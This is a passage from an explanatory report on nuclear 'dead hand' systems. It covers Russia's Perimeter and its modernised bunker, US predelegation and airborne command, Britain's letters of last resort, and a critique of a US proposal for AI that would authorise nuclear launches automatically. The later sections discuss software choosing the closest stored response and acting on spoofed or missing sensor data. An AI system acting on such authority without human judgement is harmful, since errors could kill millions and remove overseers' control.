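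In the automated mode, the officers in the bunker decide whether to send the launch order, while in the automatic mode the equipment sends it without them. Khodorkovsky notes that the leadership would first have to put the system into this automatic mode. NEWSru.co.il's *Investigation* (2026) also reports that a person is needed to activate it.

The automatic mode therefore moves the last human decision to before the bombs have gone off. An officer in the bunker would know that nuclear weapons had exploded on Russian soil and that Moscow was silent, but the leader who turns on the automatic mode might have only a radar warning or unease about a crisis.

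Khalin is about as well placed as a public witness could be, and his statement is specific. But he was describing his own work, in a paper for old comrades, and the weapon deters better if foreigners believe in it. He described a technical capability and did not say that commanders plan to use it. His part in the modernisation ended in 2010, so he may know about the later years only from colleagues. Andreyev agrees that something entered service, but the published accounts of his article include no mention of an automatic mode.

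### Podvig's reply

On 30 September, Podvig responded on his website to the three articles. He accepted that Russia had completed a major upgrade of the bunker, but rejected the idea that the system had been reactivated because, he said, it was never switched off. He found the Dossier Center's article, which quotes him, the most interesting and detailed of the three, and noted that it also avoided describing the work as a "reactivation".

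His main evidence is a poster on the history of military unit 20003, which runs the bunker. The Dossier Center found and published the poster. In the late 1970s, Soviet planners first proposed a command post with "absolute" protection, able to withstand a direct nuclear hit. Surveyors measured the rock in 1981 and confirmed that radio waves could pass through it. Construction began in 1982 and, according to the poster, continues to the present day under presidential decrees. Podvig concludes from the full chronology that the facility had been operating for some time and had never closed.

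He also thinks the reports overstated the importance of one bunker and one system. Perimeter is one of many channels for delivering a launch order, and Object 1335 is one of many reserve command posts, some of them in aircraft. Even if the mountain had been empty for years, Russia could still have retaliated after a decapitation strike.

Podvig says the automatic option, one of Khalin's two modes, already existed in the 1980s. Once the leader had issued the preliminary command, the procedure could in principle run on confirmation of an attack, with no further human input. He infers from the Belyakov memorandum that the Soviet military did not operate the system that way. He sees no sign that the upgrade has changed the basic principles of Russian command. He also doubts that an officer who merely acts on a red light is much of a safeguard.

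Podvig and the "reactivation" reports disagree about two facts. The first is whether the system had ever lapsed, and Podvig is very probably right that it had not. Danwatch writes that analysts had for decades believed Object 1335 to be dormant, but their belief is not evidence of a shutdown, and the poster and Karakaev's statement both suggest there was none. Andreyev's date of 2023 is consistent with this if he meant the upgraded equipment and not the whole bunker.

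Podvig's case is weaker on the other factual dispute, whether the automatic mode is new. Kaduk writes that the modernisation gave the leadership the ability to retaliate automatically. In response, Podvig cites the logic of the Soviet procedure and the memorandum, but neither proves that anyone had installed the necessary equipment. In 2006 he said that Perimeter had no automatic response, a statement The Insider presented alongside his new comments. The two are consistent if he meant only the command missiles in 2006 and the whole command system in 2026.

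Much of the remaining disagreement is about framing. Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear expert at Stanford University, told Danwatch that the Russians were "probably putting the Dead Hand back into operation", but the Russian press, citing the same investigation, quotes him as saying that it was undergoing a large modernisation. Podvig is unlikely to object to the second description. Andy Weber, a former American assistant secretary of defence, attributed the project to Putin's paranoia about decapitation, according to InternetUA's *Deep under the Urals They Are Hiding the "Dead Hand"* (2026). Podvig replies that any nuclear power needs a command system that can survive an attack.

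Some experts also linked the work to recent American actions in Iran, where the United States used bunker-busting bombs and, Lewis told the investigators, showed what it could do to a hostile leader. Those events came after the last of the procurement files. They may have given Russia reasons to keep digging, but they cannot explain why it started in 2018 or why Putin signed a decree in 2005.

Podvig's claim that the principles of command are unchanged is only a sensible default assumption. If the procurement files don't show who authorises a launch, they can't show that the old rules still apply either.

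### Is there AI in it?

Only one of the accounts describes the system as using artificial intelligence. Esina (2026), in *Russia Has Modernised the "Perimeter" Retaliatory Nuclear Strike System*, writes that autonomous control software that uses AI decides whether to launch the command missiles. It supposedly uses data from early-warning radars and from sensors for seismic activity, radiation and air pressure. The article appeared in Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's official newspaper.

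It gives no source for the claim, however, and the rest of the passage is unreliable. Esina describes a timer that would trigger retaliation unless somebody cancelled it, which resembles the design that Soviet planners reportedly abandoned. She also quotes a developer called Vladimir Yarynin, apparently a garbled version of Valery Yarynich. The passage seems to retell old stories about Perimeter and add the term AI. Western journalists have also called the Soviet version an AI.

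Neither Khalin, in his quoted statements, nor Podvig, in his reply, mentions AI, and an automatic mode would not need it. A few fixed rules are enough to check whether the lines are dead and the sensors have registered explosions, and 1980s electronics could have applied them. Designers who wanted a predictable trigger would have little reason to replace those rules with software that had learned its own. The refrigeration plant at Object 1335 is not evidence of AI either, because radio transmitters also produce plenty of heat.

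### One witness and many gaps

The rebuilding of the bunker is well established, supported by procurement files, satellite images and former soldiers' accounts. Perimeter's survival after 1991 is also well established. The claim that an automatic mode is available today rests on Khalin's statement. Podvig does not independently confirm it, because he was commenting on that statement and based his own argument on Soviet evidence. The Kremlin did not answer the investigators' questions.

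There is no public evidence that Russia has ever put the system into automatic mode, even for an exercise. It is also not known who besides the president would have to agree, what exactly the equipment checks, or whether anyone could call it off. Podvig presumes that under the Soviet proposal the leader would have switched the system to automatic mode by issuing the preliminary command at the start of a crisis, instead of waiting for a missile warning. If leaders switch to automatic mode only after radars have confirmed incoming missiles, a false alarm could lead to a mistaken launch only within perhaps the next half hour. If they switch when a crisis begins and leave the system on, the sensors and communication lines have to work without a serious fault for days or weeks, while both sides' forces are on alert.

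## How did the United States plan to retaliate if its leaders were killed?

Like the Soviet Union, the United States faced the danger that a surprise attack could kill its leaders. During the Cold War it relied mainly on people to make sure it could still retaliate. Presidents gave generals and admirals authority to retaliate without a president's order, and the Air Force kept a general in the air around the clock to send the launch order. The Air Force also built a rocket much like the Soviet command missile, but people would still have launched the weapons. The public record is better than for Perimeter because the U.S. government has released many of the original documents, although censors blacked out large parts.

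### Eisenhower's instructions

In the mid-1950s, Eisenhower first gave commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in the air defence of the United States. According to the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that gets secret documents released, presidents were willing to allow almost automatic use against incoming bombers but tried to prevent impulsive use in other circumstances. Eisenhower authorised broader instructions in May 1957, and officials kept revising them until May 1960. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) published a censored copy, eight years after the archive first requested it.

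The commanders with this authority included the heads of Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and missiles, and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. They could act without the president only after a major attack by Soviet or Chinese forces, such as a submarine missile strike on the United States or an assault on American forces abroad. The authority lapsed as soon as a commander could reach the president or a successor.

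The instructions also covered conventional attacks, so they went well beyond retaliation for a decapitation strike. Burr points out that if Soviet-led forces had overrun the Americans in West Germany with tanks and infantry, the commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear weapons.

The order to Strategic Air Command, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian as *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, contains the conditions closest to a dead hand. A nuclear attack on the United States had to have "in fact occurred", as confirmed by procedures the president had approved, and the commander had to be unable to communicate with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers. What he could do next is still secret. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, a parallel order, required the commander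 to warn crewed retaliatory forces that he might recall them before they reached their targets. This safeguard was useful for bombers, which took hours to arrive, but not for missiles.

At a meeting in June 1958, Eisenhower said that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that a fast response might require more delegation. He tightened the document's wording himself so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation", and he wanted only six or seven commanders to read it.

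Senior commanders seem to have passed the authority down to other admirals and generals, mostly of two-star rank, according to *Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020). One of Blair's former superiors, later the deputy head of Strategic Air Command, told Blair after retiring that he could have ordered an all-out nuclear attack at his own discretion. This is Blair's recollection of a private conversation, but instructions from 1968 do include arrangements for passing on a commander's personal authority if he was unavailable.

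### How later presidents changed them

Kennedy's advisers wanted to end predelegation. According to Blair (2014), in *MAD Fiction*, Kennedy was reluctant to overrule Eisenhower, a revered general, so he neither revoked Eisenhower's instructions nor signed new ones. General Thomas Power, who ran Strategic Air Command during the Cuban missile crisis, was sure he could send the launch order if the lines to Kennedy went down. If Blair is right, Kennedy and Power may have had different ideas during the crisis about who could start a nuclear war.

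Lyndon Johnson approved a simplified version in March 1964, under the code name Furtherance. According to notes by his military aide, commanders who couldn't reach him were to turn to the vice president and then to the secretary of defence, Robert McNamara. There was no vice president at the time, so McNamara came next, even though the Speaker of the House of Representatives was next in line for the presidency.

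At a meeting in October 1968, President Johnson's advisers unanimously asked him to change the instructions for nuclear retaliation, according to the record published in Burr (2012), *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*. Under the existing instructions, if the president died or disappeared during an attack, commanders were to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and regardless of which country was responsible. "This was dangerous," the national security adviser, Walt Rostow, told Johnson. The new instructions allowed a limited response against the country responsible and called for a conventional response to a conventional attack. Johnson approved them the next day.

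For at least four years, the American plan depended on officers whose orders left them almost nothing to decide. A general who refused to destroy China for something the Soviet Union had done, or who held back because a single explosion looked like an accident, would have been disobeying orders. Having a human in such a system gives little protection unless the instructions leave room for judgement.

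It is unclear when predelegation ended, or whether all of it did. In 2020 Blair wrote that every president from Eisenhower to Ronald Reagan had kept it in some form, and that Bill Clinton and his defence secretary, William Perry, quietly rolled it back in about 1993. He based this on conversations with senior generals, and Perry confirmed it. But in 1998 the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited unnamed sources who said that some elements still existed, and a White House official would not comment. Perry's confirmation is better evidence than the unnamed sources, though the two accounts could both be true if Clinton withdrew only part of the authority. In 2012 Burr still considered the question open, because the government may have replaced predelegation with plans for keeping a legal successor alive.

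### Did America have its own doomsday machine?

In the 1993 article that revealed Perimeter to American readers, Blair argued that the United States had its own version, with "less technical gadgetry but more distribution of launching authority". He meant that American commanders could order retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and there were signs of nuclear explosions at home, much the same conditions that would set off the Soviet system. He assumed that these arrangements were still in force, but he later said that Clinton was withdrawing them at about that time.

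The Soviet and American arrangements set similar conditions for retaliation. If the officers in the Soviet bunker made the final decision, they were in much the same position as an American general who had been given authority in advance to launch nuclear weapons.

But Perimeter's officers could act only after the leader switched the system on in a crisis, while American commanders held their authority at all times. Many more people could also have misused the American authority. The military held all the codes needed for a valid launch order, and Blair, a former missile launch officer, writes that a crew could not have told whether an order came from the president or from someone acting without permission. He says the Clinton administration left the codes with the military.

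The American system also left more room for human judgement, at least after 1968, when commanders could choose a smaller strike. "Doomsday machine" is therefore a misleading name for it. Kahn's term described an imaginary machine that was frightening because nobody could stop it. The main worry about predelegation was that it let too many people start a war.

### Command posts in the air

Predelegation was useless if the generals died with the president. From 1961 to 1990 the Air Force therefore kept at least one EC-135, a jet fitted out as a command post, in the air at all times, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Air Force Moving to Take Navy's 'Looking Glass' Mission* (2026). The mission was called Looking Glass because the aircraft mirrored the command post on the ground. The senior officer on board held predelegated authority.

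The aircraft's crew could pass launch orders to crews on the ground. They could also launch land-based missiles themselves, over a radio link called the Airborne Launch Control System, if the missiles' underground control centres were out of action. In an April 1967 test, an EC-135 crew launched a Minuteman missile from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. As with Perimeter, the missile would launch without any action by the local crew, but the aircraft's crew had to send the command.

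The control centres had their own backup, which used a timer. Launching a squadron of 50 missiles normally takes two crews, but Blair explains that one surviving crew can do it alone. After that crew votes to launch, the missiles launch after at least half an hour unless another surviving crew vetoes it. However, since 1977 crews have needed an unlock code that arrives with the launch order, so someone must still give the order.

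Looking Glass had technical weaknesses. Blair served in its support unit in the early 1970s, when studies showed that the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion, a burst of energy that damages electronics, could leave the pilot unable to steer within minutes. The aircraft's most reliable radios had a short range, and its long-range antenna, a wire about three miles long that unwound behind it, tended to jam. Blair saw these faults at first hand, though he also had a reason to stress them, since he spent much of his later career arguing that American command links were too weak. He accepts that the military has since protected the electronics of its command aircraft.

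The Looking Glass mission continues in a reduced form. *USSTRATCOM Looking Glass team visits Keesler AFB* (Canida, 2026) reports that the Navy took it over in 1998 with the E-6B, which also relays orders to submarines, and that crews now spend part of their alert time on the ground. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Navy's next aircraft, the E-130J, will serve only the submarines. The Air Force is therefore taking back airborne command of the land-based missiles. *Air Force to Take Back on Looking Glass Mission for Nuclear C3*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the service approached industry in December 2025 about a new aircraft.

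### A rocket that broadcast orders

The United States had command missiles well before the Soviet Union did. Strategic Air Command asked for an Emergency Rocket Communications System in September 1961 and had three small rockets ready in Nebraska by July 1963. These stood in the open, so in late 1967 Strategic Air Command moved the system to Minuteman II missiles in protected silos in Missouri. Each missile carried two radio transmitters in place of a warhead. Official histories differ on the number of missiles. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Emergency Rocket Communications System* lists six at first and up to twelve by the mid-1980s, while Hill Air Force Base's *ERCS System* lists ten from the start.

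The rocket would fly very high and broadcast the launch order for up to 30 minutes to every bomber and ground station within its line of sight. In a 1974 test, Pacific Command received the message clearly for 22 minutes.

All this closely resembles the Soviet system, but the Soviet command missiles sent signals that launched the weapons in their silos directly, while the American rockets sent a recorded order that people would still have had to act on. According to Blair, a command aircraft, probably Looking Glass, would fly towards the Missouri base and radio the launch order, a string of letters and numbers, to its missile crews. The crews in charge of the rockets, whom Blair says the Air Force chose for their sonorous voices, would then read the order aloud into a device that stored the recording in the rocket's transmitter. They would then fire the rocket.

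The official accounts fit this description. Hill Air Force Base describes coded messages to Strategic Air Command's units, and FAS's *Emergency Rocket Communications System (ERCS)* (1998) gives the purpose as linking command posts to launch control centres, where the crews sat. The main source to suggest otherwise is The War Zone's *This ICBM-Launched Satellite Could Transmit Nuclear Codes When Nothing Else Was Left*, which says that if the crews were dead, "one would imagine" that a backup system received the code and launched the missiles automatically. This is only a guess, though it has some basis, since an aircraft could launch the same missiles by radio.

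The museum describes the rockets as a way to send orders if the command systems on the ground and in the air were both destroyed. Blair thinks this overstates their independence, because the missile crews normally needed an order from the aircraft before they could record a message. The aircraft had a limited and less reliable ability to load a message and fire a rocket directly. The rockets could spread an order over a much larger area, but somebody had to be alive to give it. The Air Force shut the system down in 1991, after secure communications satellites made it unnecessary.

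### Submarines and Britain's letters

Speed matters most for missiles in silos, because an enemy knows where they are. In Blair's timeline of a Russian attack, if the president orders a launch on warning of the attack, land-based missiles leave their silos 22 to 27 minutes after the Russian launch, just before the first Russian warheads land. Submarines begin firing only after 35 to 40 minutes, so even a very fast decision would not launch any of their missiles before the attack hit. A slower decision would probably not cause any of those missiles to be lost, since submarines at sea can survive for weeks or months.

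The Navy has used that extra time for safety. According to Blair, a secret Pentagon investigation in the 1990s found that hackers could have taken control of a radio transmitter used to send launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy changed its procedures so that crews would not immediately carry out an unexpected launch order. The Air Force did not do the same for its missile crews, because its missiles might have been destroyed during the delay.

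But submarines still need an order to launch, and Blair expected the American command network to collapse within minutes, or at most hours, of a first strike.

Britain prepares for the loss of its government with letters of last resort. All its nuclear weapons are on four submarines, at least one of which is always on patrol. Each new prime minister writes the same letter by hand to all four commanders, and each submarine carries its copy in a safe. The commander opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. The commander reportedly makes a series of checks first, including listening for BBC Radio 4. The prime minister's options are said to include ordering retaliation, ordering no retaliation, leaving the decision to the commander and placing the submarine under an ally's command. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

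Britain's letters of last resort serve the same purpose as a dead hand, but people carry out the instructions. Unlike Perimeter, a letter can also forbid retaliation, and no attacker can know whether it does. Britain has made the letters' existence public and kept only their contents secret, so they can deter an attacker in a way that Eisenhower's secret instructions could not. The drawback is that British submarine crews must be able to launch without a code from shore, which American crews can no longer do.

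### One person and a few minutes

In the United States today, the president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. In a 2021 memorandum cited by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), General Mark Milley, then the country's most senior military officer, wrote that he was in the "chain of communication" for a nuclear launch but not in the chain of command. Officers are required to obey only legal orders, but CRS expects doubts about an order's legality to lead to consultation and changes to the order more often than to a refusal.

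Blair estimated that under launch on warning, officers would have about a minute to brief the president, who would then have roughly six minutes to decide. The president is free to wait, but General Lee Butler, who commanded the strategic forces at the end of the Cold War, said that in practice planners had built a system that "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch" before the first warhead arrived. People who play the president in exercises have complained of the same pressure. Under guidance from 2013, still in force when Blair wrote in 2020, the Pentagon was to rely less on launch on warning but keep it available.

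Several members of Congress want to limit the president's authority, but mostly over the first use of nuclear weapons. Both sides of that debate accept that there would be no time to consult Congress during a nuclear attack. Columbia University professors Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed a quicker check, in which the defence secretary would confirm that an order came from the president and the attorney general would confirm that it was legal. Whitlark argues in *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?* that even this could cause a dangerous delay. The check could also make decapitation easier, since an attacker might block retaliation by killing any one of three people. However, the proposal would let deputies stand in for the two officials.

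A president who waited out an attack before retaliating would have to trust that the command system, or a successor, would survive it. Blair thought that if a president chose to wait, someone on the emergency call would almost certainly ask whether to delegate launch authority.

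## What did the 2019 proposal for an American dead hand say, and does its case hold?

In August 2019, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence suggested that the United States might have to delegate launch authority to a machine (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019, *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*). They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving presidents too little time to respond to an attack, and that an AI system could respond in time by following instructions the president had approved beforehand. Adam Lowther taught courses on nuclear command for the Air Force, and Curtis McGiffin was an associate dean at the Air Force Institute of Technology. The Air Force's Air University republished their essay on its website, but that is not an official endorsement.

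Lowther and McGiffin were right that a surprise attack from close to the coast could kill a president before he gave an order. They had weaker evidence that the time to respond is shrinking in general. An automatic system would save time mainly by removing the people who might notice a mistake.

### From shrinking time to a machine

The essay is built around attack-time compression, the claim that newer weapons leave leaders too little time to detect an attack, decide and give orders. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States. Missiles cut this to half an hour or less. Lowther and McGiffin expected two newer kinds of weapon to cut it again: hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, and cruise missiles that are hard to see on radar. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

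1. Deterrence works only if an enemy believes that the United States can detect a surprise attack, decide on a response and direct its forces to carry it out.
2. New Russian and Chinese weapons are shrinking the time for all this, in the worst case to about six minutes.
3. Neither the existing command system nor the plan to modernise the nuclear forces takes the loss of time into account.
4. The more familiar remedies all have serious drawbacks.
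5. An AI system could detect, decide and direct much faster than people can.

They conclude that the United States may need to build such a system.

The essay considers three of the more familiar remedies. One is to strengthen the United States' second-strike forces so that they could survive a surprise attack, for instance by moving land-based missiles around on roads and railways instead of keeping them in silos. Lowther and McGiffin object that many Americans would die before any response, that the leadership might die with them, and that the attack would damage the remaining forces and communications. Strengthening the second strike would also require radical changes to a modernisation plan that was already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years.

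Preemption would mean striking first once intelligence showed that an enemy was preparing to attack. Lowther and McGiffin call this "antithetical to American values", though they think it might be more acceptable than the destruction of American society. The United States could instead put missiles close to Russia and China, so that their leaders had as little time to respond to an attack as the president and would agree to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin believe this is essentially how the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles came about, but they admit the approach fails if a single power, such as China, refuses to take part.

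They then offer AI as a fourth option. The president would decide ahead of time how to respond to different attacks. The system would detect an attack, choose the appropriate response from those the president had approved, and direct the forces to carry it out. As an example of how this might work, they point to a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which they think could help a computer interpret the sequence of events in a nuclear attack.

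The essay is more cautious than its title. Lowther and McGiffin write that AI is "no panacea" and that its failures are numerous. They point out that a program can learn the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, while nuclear war offers no such practice, so a system that learns would be much harder to design than one with a few narrow tasks. They expect AI to relieve time pressure only "to a small degree". They mainly wanted to show that current plans ignored the problem, and they write that whether America builds the AI system, picks another option or does something else is "not our primary concern". Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, nevertheless thought they clearly favoured the AI option.

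Even if the essay is right about the drawbacks of the other three options, they support the AI system only if its own drawbacks are smaller, and the essay hardly compares them. It rejects riding out an attack because Americans would die and the command system would be damaged, but it doesn't consider how many people would die if the AI system responded to an attack that wasn't happening.

### The 2024 design

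By March 2024 Lowther and McGiffin had both moved to the National Institute for Deterrence Studies and had dropped most of their caution. In *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024), they cited China's growing arsenal, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and its nuclear threats, and North Korea's build-up, while the United States had not added a single weapon. These are reasons to worry about deterrence in general, but they have little to do with time, because a bigger arsenal doesn't make any missile arrive sooner. Lowther and McGiffin do treat the number of enemy weapons as part of the time problem, perhaps because a larger and more varied attack is harder to assess.

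The new article is much more specific about how the system would work. After an election, in peacetime, the president would review a comprehensive set of possible first strikes with advisers and choose a response to each. The system would store these choices and could then run in either of two modes.

In manual mode, AI would process the data from satellites and radars faster than the current system does. If it detected an attack, it would show the president the stored response closest to what he had chosen for such a case. The president would still give the order. The authors accept that the system is not a dead hand in this mode.

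In automatic mode, the system would detect incoming weapons, match the attack to the closest stored response and authorise the launch itself. The president might switch to this mode during a nuclear crisis and warn the adversary that any strike on the United States would bring an automatic response. Lowther and McGiffin hope this warning would encourage restraint, so that the system would never have to act.

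They also describe a safeguard against errors. Several algorithms of different designs would carry out each task, such as deciding whether an infrared signal came from a long-range missile, and the result would go forward only if they all agreed. If they disagreed, a person would have to step in. They compare the algorithms to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes are in different places, but it is far from certain that the algorithms would have different weaknesses.

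Lowther and McGiffin say that their design gives AI no authority to decide. They base it on a control scheme that the Naval Postgraduate School developed for autonomous vessels, in which AI interprets the sensor data while people plan the high-level decisions in advance. They are right in the sense that the president would have chosen every response on the list, but somebody or something still has to judge which scenario is happening. Suppose the president has prepared for a large Russian attack on the missile silos and for a single missile from North Korea, and the satellites then see four missiles rising from the Pacific. Neither scenario fits, and in automatic mode the software would pick the closer one. American planners made this kind of mistake without a computer. Until 1968, their instructions would have had commanders attack China for something the Soviet Union had done.

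The best part of the 2024 article is its criticism of how presidents prepare. According to Lowther and McGiffin, presidents take no part in the regular nuclear command exercises, so a president would make the decision for the first time during a real attack, with less than ten minutes to absorb the information while aides tried to move him to safety. Thinking through the options beforehand would surely help, but a president could do that, and join the exercises, without anybody building an automatic mode.

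### How it differs from Perimeter

Lowther and McGiffin write that an American dead hand would serve a purpose similar to Perimeter's. But the American system would act on quite different evidence in its automatic mode.

| | Perimeter as it entered service | American proposal, manual mode | American proposal, automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and lost contact with the leader | Detection of incoming weapons | Detection of incoming weapons |
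| Choice of response | A launch order broadcast to the surviving missiles | The president chooses, after seeing the closest stored response | Software selects the closest stored response |
| Human role | The leader gives permission in advance, and officers in a bunker probably give the final order | The president gives the order | The president chooses responses in peacetime and turns the mode on in a crisis |
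| What the adversary is told | Nothing | Nothing in particular | That any strike will bring an automatic response |

Perimeter was meant for use after nuclear weapons had exploded and the leadership in Moscow could not be reached. The proposed American system would launch while the enemy's weapons were still in flight, even if the president was alive and talking to his advisers. That makes it an automated form of launch on warning, and "dead hand" is a misleading name for it. Field noted the same difference in 2019, writing that the American system would not necessarily wait for a nuclear explosion.

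Perimeter had much better evidence of an attack than the American system would have, and probably a person to weigh it. The 2024 article obscures this by describing Perimeter as cruder than it was. In its account, the system takes a loss of contact with the leadership to mean that an American strike has killed them, and then launches the command missiles. The article leaves out the sensors that had to register nuclear explosions and the officers in the bunker.

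The American design is better than Perimeter in two other respects. It could answer a limited attack with a limited response, whereas Perimeter's command missiles seem to have had only one message to broadcast. It would also be public, avoiding the Soviet mistake of building a deterrent and then hiding it. It is less clear whether an adversary would believe the announcement. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a state would be very unlikely to share the source code of such a system and might be tempted to bluff about having one.

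### Are the minutes really disappearing?

Less than a month after the first essay, War on the Rocks published a reply by Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction and an Army reservist. In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) was happy for AI to help sort intelligence. He recalled that in 1962 the CIA had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship, the Aleksandrovsk, at a base known to store nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the missile crisis. But he rejected nearly everything else in Lowther and McGiffin's case, beginning with the claim that new weapons had changed the strategic situation.

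O'Brien's most surprising argument was that Russia's Avangard, a hypersonic glide vehicle, would give the president more time than an ordinary intercontinental missile would, because it is slower over a long distance. A rocket accelerates such a vehicle to great speed, and it then glides through the upper atmosphere, where it can change course.

Later calculations support him only in part. In *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, Tracy and Wright (2021) modelled the flight of an experimental American glider and compared it with a ballistic missile on the same rocket. A ballistic missile normally takes the path that needs the least energy, which carries it more than 1,000 kilometres above the Earth, but it can also fly a lower, shorter path called a depressed trajectory. They found that the glider was slower than a missile on the depressed trajectory but modestly faster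 than one on the normal path. So a glider would probably arrive a little earlier than the missiles O'Brien had in mind, not later. Air resistance slows gliders considerably. One that starts at 6 kilometres per second has lost half its speed after 6,000 kilometres, whereas a ballistic missile spends most of its flight above the atmosphere.

Tracy and Wright also tested the claim that gliders can evade early warning. Gliders launch on large rockets, which existing satellites easily detect. They then become so hot that the older American warning satellites could detect a typical one for the first 19 minutes of its glide, about three quarters of its maximum range. The newer satellites could probably track it almost to the end. Tracy and Wright concluded that hypersonic gliders are unlikely to meaningfully reduce the time available to respond. They used American test data rather than measurements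 of the Avangard, but drag and heat affect a Russian glider in the same way.

Lowther and McGiffin have a better case on radar than O'Brien allowed. Because a glider flies low, the curve of the Earth hides it from a ground radar until it is within a few hundred kilometres. A radar near the target might detect a glider travelling at 3 kilometres per second only two or three minutes before impact, though radars along the route could detect it sooner. Radars confirm an attack by ordinary missiles much earlier in the flight. A president facing an attack by gliders might therefore have about as much time as before, but would have to rely on satellites alone for most of it.

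Faster software would not solve that problem, because it cannot analyse a radar signal that has not arrived yet. In 2024 the authors cited dual phenomenology, the use of both satellites and radars to confirm an attack, as an example of the redundancy that any command system should have. Their system would gain little time against gliders if it waited for both, but acting on satellite data alone would remove that redundancy.

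Lowther and McGiffin take the six-minute figure from a RAND engineer's quote about another kind of weapon, the hypersonic cruise missile, whose engine burns fuel with air from the atmosphere. In *Hypersonic Cruise Missiles*, Wright and Tracy (2024) found that the missiles now in development can reach only about seven times the speed of sound, because their jet-type fuel gives too little energy at higher speeds. At that speed a missile covers roughly 750 kilometres in six minutes. It could not arrive from Russia in that time, but it could from a ship or submarine off the American coast. Russia's Zircon is slower and has a reported range of only about 400 kilometres.

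Such a missile could reach Washington quickly and would make a decapitation strike easier, though submarines have long been able to attempt one. But the American missile silos lie far inland, well beyond Zircon's reported range, so this weapon could not both kill the president and destroy the land-based missiles within six minutes. If the president died, a successor or a general on a command aircraft would have more than six minutes to act.

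Lowther and McGiffin also use the six-minute figure in two ways, first as a missile's flight time and later as the most time a president might have to decide. Both can't be true of the same attack, because detecting the missile and transmitting the order also take time. Bruce Blair estimated that a president would have about six minutes to decide in an ordinary attack by missiles launched from Russia. Presidents have faced that limit for decades, which may be a good reason to change the system but is not evidence that new weapons have made the problem worse.

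O'Brien had simpler answers to the other weapons on the list. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross an ocean, could destroy a port, but it could not reach Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska and would have trouble getting close enough to Washington. Cruise missiles fired from submarines are hard to detect, but that was already true in the Cold War, when potentially dozens of Soviet submarines could have launched them at the capital. O'Brien thought Russia wanted all these weapons mainly to get past American missile defences, as Vladimir Putin had said openly. Even so, they could be used for other purposes.

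Most cruise missiles are also slow. They are dangerous because they can arrive undetected, and a system triggered by detecting incoming weapons can't respond to an attack it hasn't detected. Better software might pick out a faint radar track that operators would miss, which is a good argument for using AI in air defence but a weak one for letting it launch nuclear missiles based on such a track.

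In 2024 Lowther and McGiffin wrote that the need to speed up detection and decisions was "generally recognized" and moved on to the design. They did not mention O'Brien or discuss the speed and range of particular weapons, so the objection that the time available to respond has not shrunk much remains unanswered, apart from the narrower problems of radar confirmation and attacks from near the coast.

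### What would a faster response achieve?

Even if the time had shrunk, that would matter only if the United States had to respond within it. O'Brien pointed out that some American missile submarines are always at sea, where an attack on land cannot reach them. The political scientist Michael Horowitz likewise told Field that a country with a secure second strike can absorb some changes in the speed of an attack "because you always have the ability to retaliate".

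Lowther and McGiffin answered that a second strike comes only after many Americans have died. That is true, but an automatic launch would not stop the incoming warheads, so the same people would die. A quick response saves lives only if it destroys enemy weapons not yet launched, or if the promise of it deters the attack. Lowther and McGiffin give no reason to think that a faster launch of the missiles in silos would deter an enemy that the submarines did not.

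The 2019 essay's example of a stronger second strike is making the land-based missiles mobile. It does not discuss the American missile submarines, which already provide a secure second strike. The submarines could become less secure if other countries learned to find them. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI able to do this reliably could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate. That would strengthen the case for speed, but also the case for spending money on hiding the submarines.

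The remaining problem is decapitation. Submarines that survive still need an order, and the president might never give one if the attack came from near the coast. O'Brien proposed cheaper remedies, such as mobile command posts, spare communication links, and restoring in-flight refueling to the president's aircraft so that it could stay up for extra hours. He also suggested sending submarines out with a letter of last resort, as Britain does. These remedies are safer than an automatic system, but the aircraft helps only if the president reaches it in time, and American submarine crews, unlike British ones, could not act on a letter without a code from shore.

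Still, each of these remedies leaves the decision with a person and either gives that person more time or makes time less important. Schwartz and Horowitz also argue that stronger second-strike forces would reduce the temptation to automate. They advise NATO countries against automatic systems because of the risks of malfunction, hacking and escalation.

The other two options that Lowther and McGiffin rejected are also unattractive. Preemption would mean starting a nuclear war on evidence even weaker than a satellite warning. The United States has already tried putting missiles close to an adversary, but they mention only the good result, the 1987 treaty. The Pershing II missiles that helped bring it about also made the Soviet work on Perimeter urgent. Putting missiles close to Russia again might well encourage it to rely more on its own dead hand.

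### Would the machine know what was happening?

O'Brien's last main objection, which would apply however fast the weapons were, is that an adversary could corrupt or cut off the information the system depends on. Before a war, an adversary has good reason to feed American sensors false information. Once fighting starts, it is likely to make satellites, radars and communication links some of its first targets, in some cases because conventional forces use them too. Go players, he noted, always know which stones are on the board, but a nuclear command system would have to act while losing some of its information.

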